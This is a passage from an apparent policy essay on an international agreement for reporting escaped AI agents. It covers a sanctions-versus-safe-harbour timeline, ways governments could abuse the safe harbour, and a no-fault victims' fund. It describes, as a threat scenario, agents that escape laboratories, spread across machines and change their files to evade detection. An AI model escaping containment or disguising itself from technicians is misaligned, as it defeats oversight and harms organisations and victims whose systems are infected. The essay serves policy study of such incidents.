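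| 48 hours | A firm abroad finds a strange program, blames ordinary criminals and wipes its server, destroying the logs. (640) | Technicians clear most of the remaining machines. A cloud company restores an innocent customer's account that it had closed by mistake. (8) |
| 72 hours | So many organisations have found the agents that the ministry expects exposure. It reports, and the neighbours impose sanctions. (2,560) | Technicians still can't clear three machines. The panel narrows the traffic block to two data centres. (3) |

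The ministry acts sensibly in both columns. Under the threat of sanctions, it reports only when staying silent no longer helps it, and by then the neighbours have 64 times as many machines to clean. Under the agreement, it still faces a traffic block, and a foreign team learns something about how its agents disguise themselves.

The numbers depend on the recognition signs working. If the agents changed their files faster than technicians could describe them, an early report would slow the spread without stopping it, and the block would last much longer. The neighbours would still be better off than if they had spent three days not knowing what they were dealing with. But the ministry might regret calling, and other governments would notice.

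### How governments might abuse the safe harbour

A state that reports many escapes may be reckless, but it may also be more honest than other states or run more AI. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how often a system fails, how widely people use it, and how readily they report incidents. They could compare incidents with miles driven for self-driving cars in California, but governments have no agreed equivalent for AI agents. Hours of operation might serve.

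The agreement should therefore base any increase in a government's charge on the causes of incidents, not the number of reports. After each incident, the government would have to explain what went wrong and what it had changed. If the same weakness led to another escape within a year and the government had not made the promised repair, it would pay a larger charge. A new kind of failure would not raise the charge, so a government that reported one accident would not pay more for reporting a different one later.

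A government might also wait to report an incident until a journalist or a foreign agency was about to expose it, and then claim the protection. The gradual deduction for lateness would depend on when the government's own officials learned of the incident, so a ministry that had known for a week would gain nothing by reporting an hour before the newspaper article. Investigators would need reliable dates to enforce this. Laboratories could regularly send an outside body cryptographic fingerprints of their logs, which would make later changes obvious without revealing the contents.

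False and trivial reports are a smaller danger if a first notice is easy to check. The Future Society warns that compulsory systems can produce poor reports that organisations file only to comply. The desk could treat doubtful notices as alerts and send expensive help only after it had some evidence that the agents existed. A government that invented an accident to obtain money or emergency computing would have to repay the cost and would lose its protection. Punishing honest false alarms, however, would bring back the delay that the agreement is meant to prevent.

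The hardest case is a deliberate attack that a government calls an accident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises the related danger that someone could cause incidents on purpose to keep strict limits on AI development in place. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely determine it in the first hours. They note that the International Health Regulations likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

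Helping before anyone knows the cause still makes sense, because the neighbours must stop the agents either way. An attacker that claimed protection would have to hand over a list of infected machines within a day, which would ruin most attacks. But it could steal data quickly before reporting, then blame a faulty agent. The panel could demand the operator's logs and suspend the protection if the government refused, but a skilled attacker might forge the logs. The safe harbour should therefore never prevent a state from defending itself against an ongoing attack.

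### Paying victims without proving fault

A clinic that loses its appointment system for a week needs money whether or not the foreign government that caused the problem reported it promptly. Members could compensate such victims from a no-fault fund. Victims would have to show that the reported agents had damaged their systems, but not that a laboratory or government had been careless.

Even this limited proof can be difficult. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that existing liability systems can measure the damage from AI incidents, but that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. A no-fault fund avoids most of that dispute, but its administrators would still have to distinguish damage by the escaped agents from damage by ordinary hackers. The disks that cloud companies save in the first hours would therefore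 matter to victims as well as to investigators.

The fund could be affordable if it brought earlier warnings. Suppose 20 members each have a 10 percent chance of an escape each year, for an average of two escapes a year. If prompt warnings limit the damage to 20 units per escape, the fund pays out 40 units a year, or 2 per member. If members hide escapes and each escape does 100 units of damage, the damage totals 200 units a year, or 10 per member.

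Equal contributions to the fund would reward carelessness. In the earlier example, better containment costs a government 2 units a year and cuts its chance of an escape from 20 percent to 10 percent. A member that drops it saves those 2 units and raises the fund's average payout by 2 units a year, but its own contribution rises by only a tenth of a unit.

The charge for reporting would not fully correct this. With all three terms and a charge of 5, an escape leaves the home state 12 units worse off: 15 of direct harm, 12 from the remaining protective measures and lost reputation, and the charge of 5, minus 20 in help. Containment prevents such a loss about once in ten years, so it saves 1.2 units a year but costs 2. A surcharge of slightly more than 0.8 units a year on members without proper containment would make containment worthwhile.

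The surcharge should depend on inspections of laboratories, not on their accident records, so that a government could lower its contribution by improving its precautions but not by hiding an escape. The international rules on mad cow disease made a similar change when they began to rate countries by their controls. Military laboratories would resist inspections, but members could assume the worst about any laboratory that refused and charge its government the full surcharge.

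Victims could still sue for losses above what the fund paid. In return for payment, each member would give up its claims against the reporting state up to the amount paid, so that no government could collect twice. The fund would bear the cost unless the reporting state had forfeited its protection, in which case the fund could recover the money from that state.

A single catastrophe could exhaust the fund. Members could cap payments for each incident and divide the available money in proportion to losses, starting with hospitals and households, but many victims would then be only partly compensated. The Future Society suggests that governments consider strict liability, which requires payment without proof of negligence, for serious incidents where fault is impractical to prove. A country could apply this to its own AI companies and require them to carry insurance, so that the companies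 paid for some of the damage above the cap. State laboratories would instead need a guarantee from their governments, and victims would again depend on a foreign government's willingness to pay.
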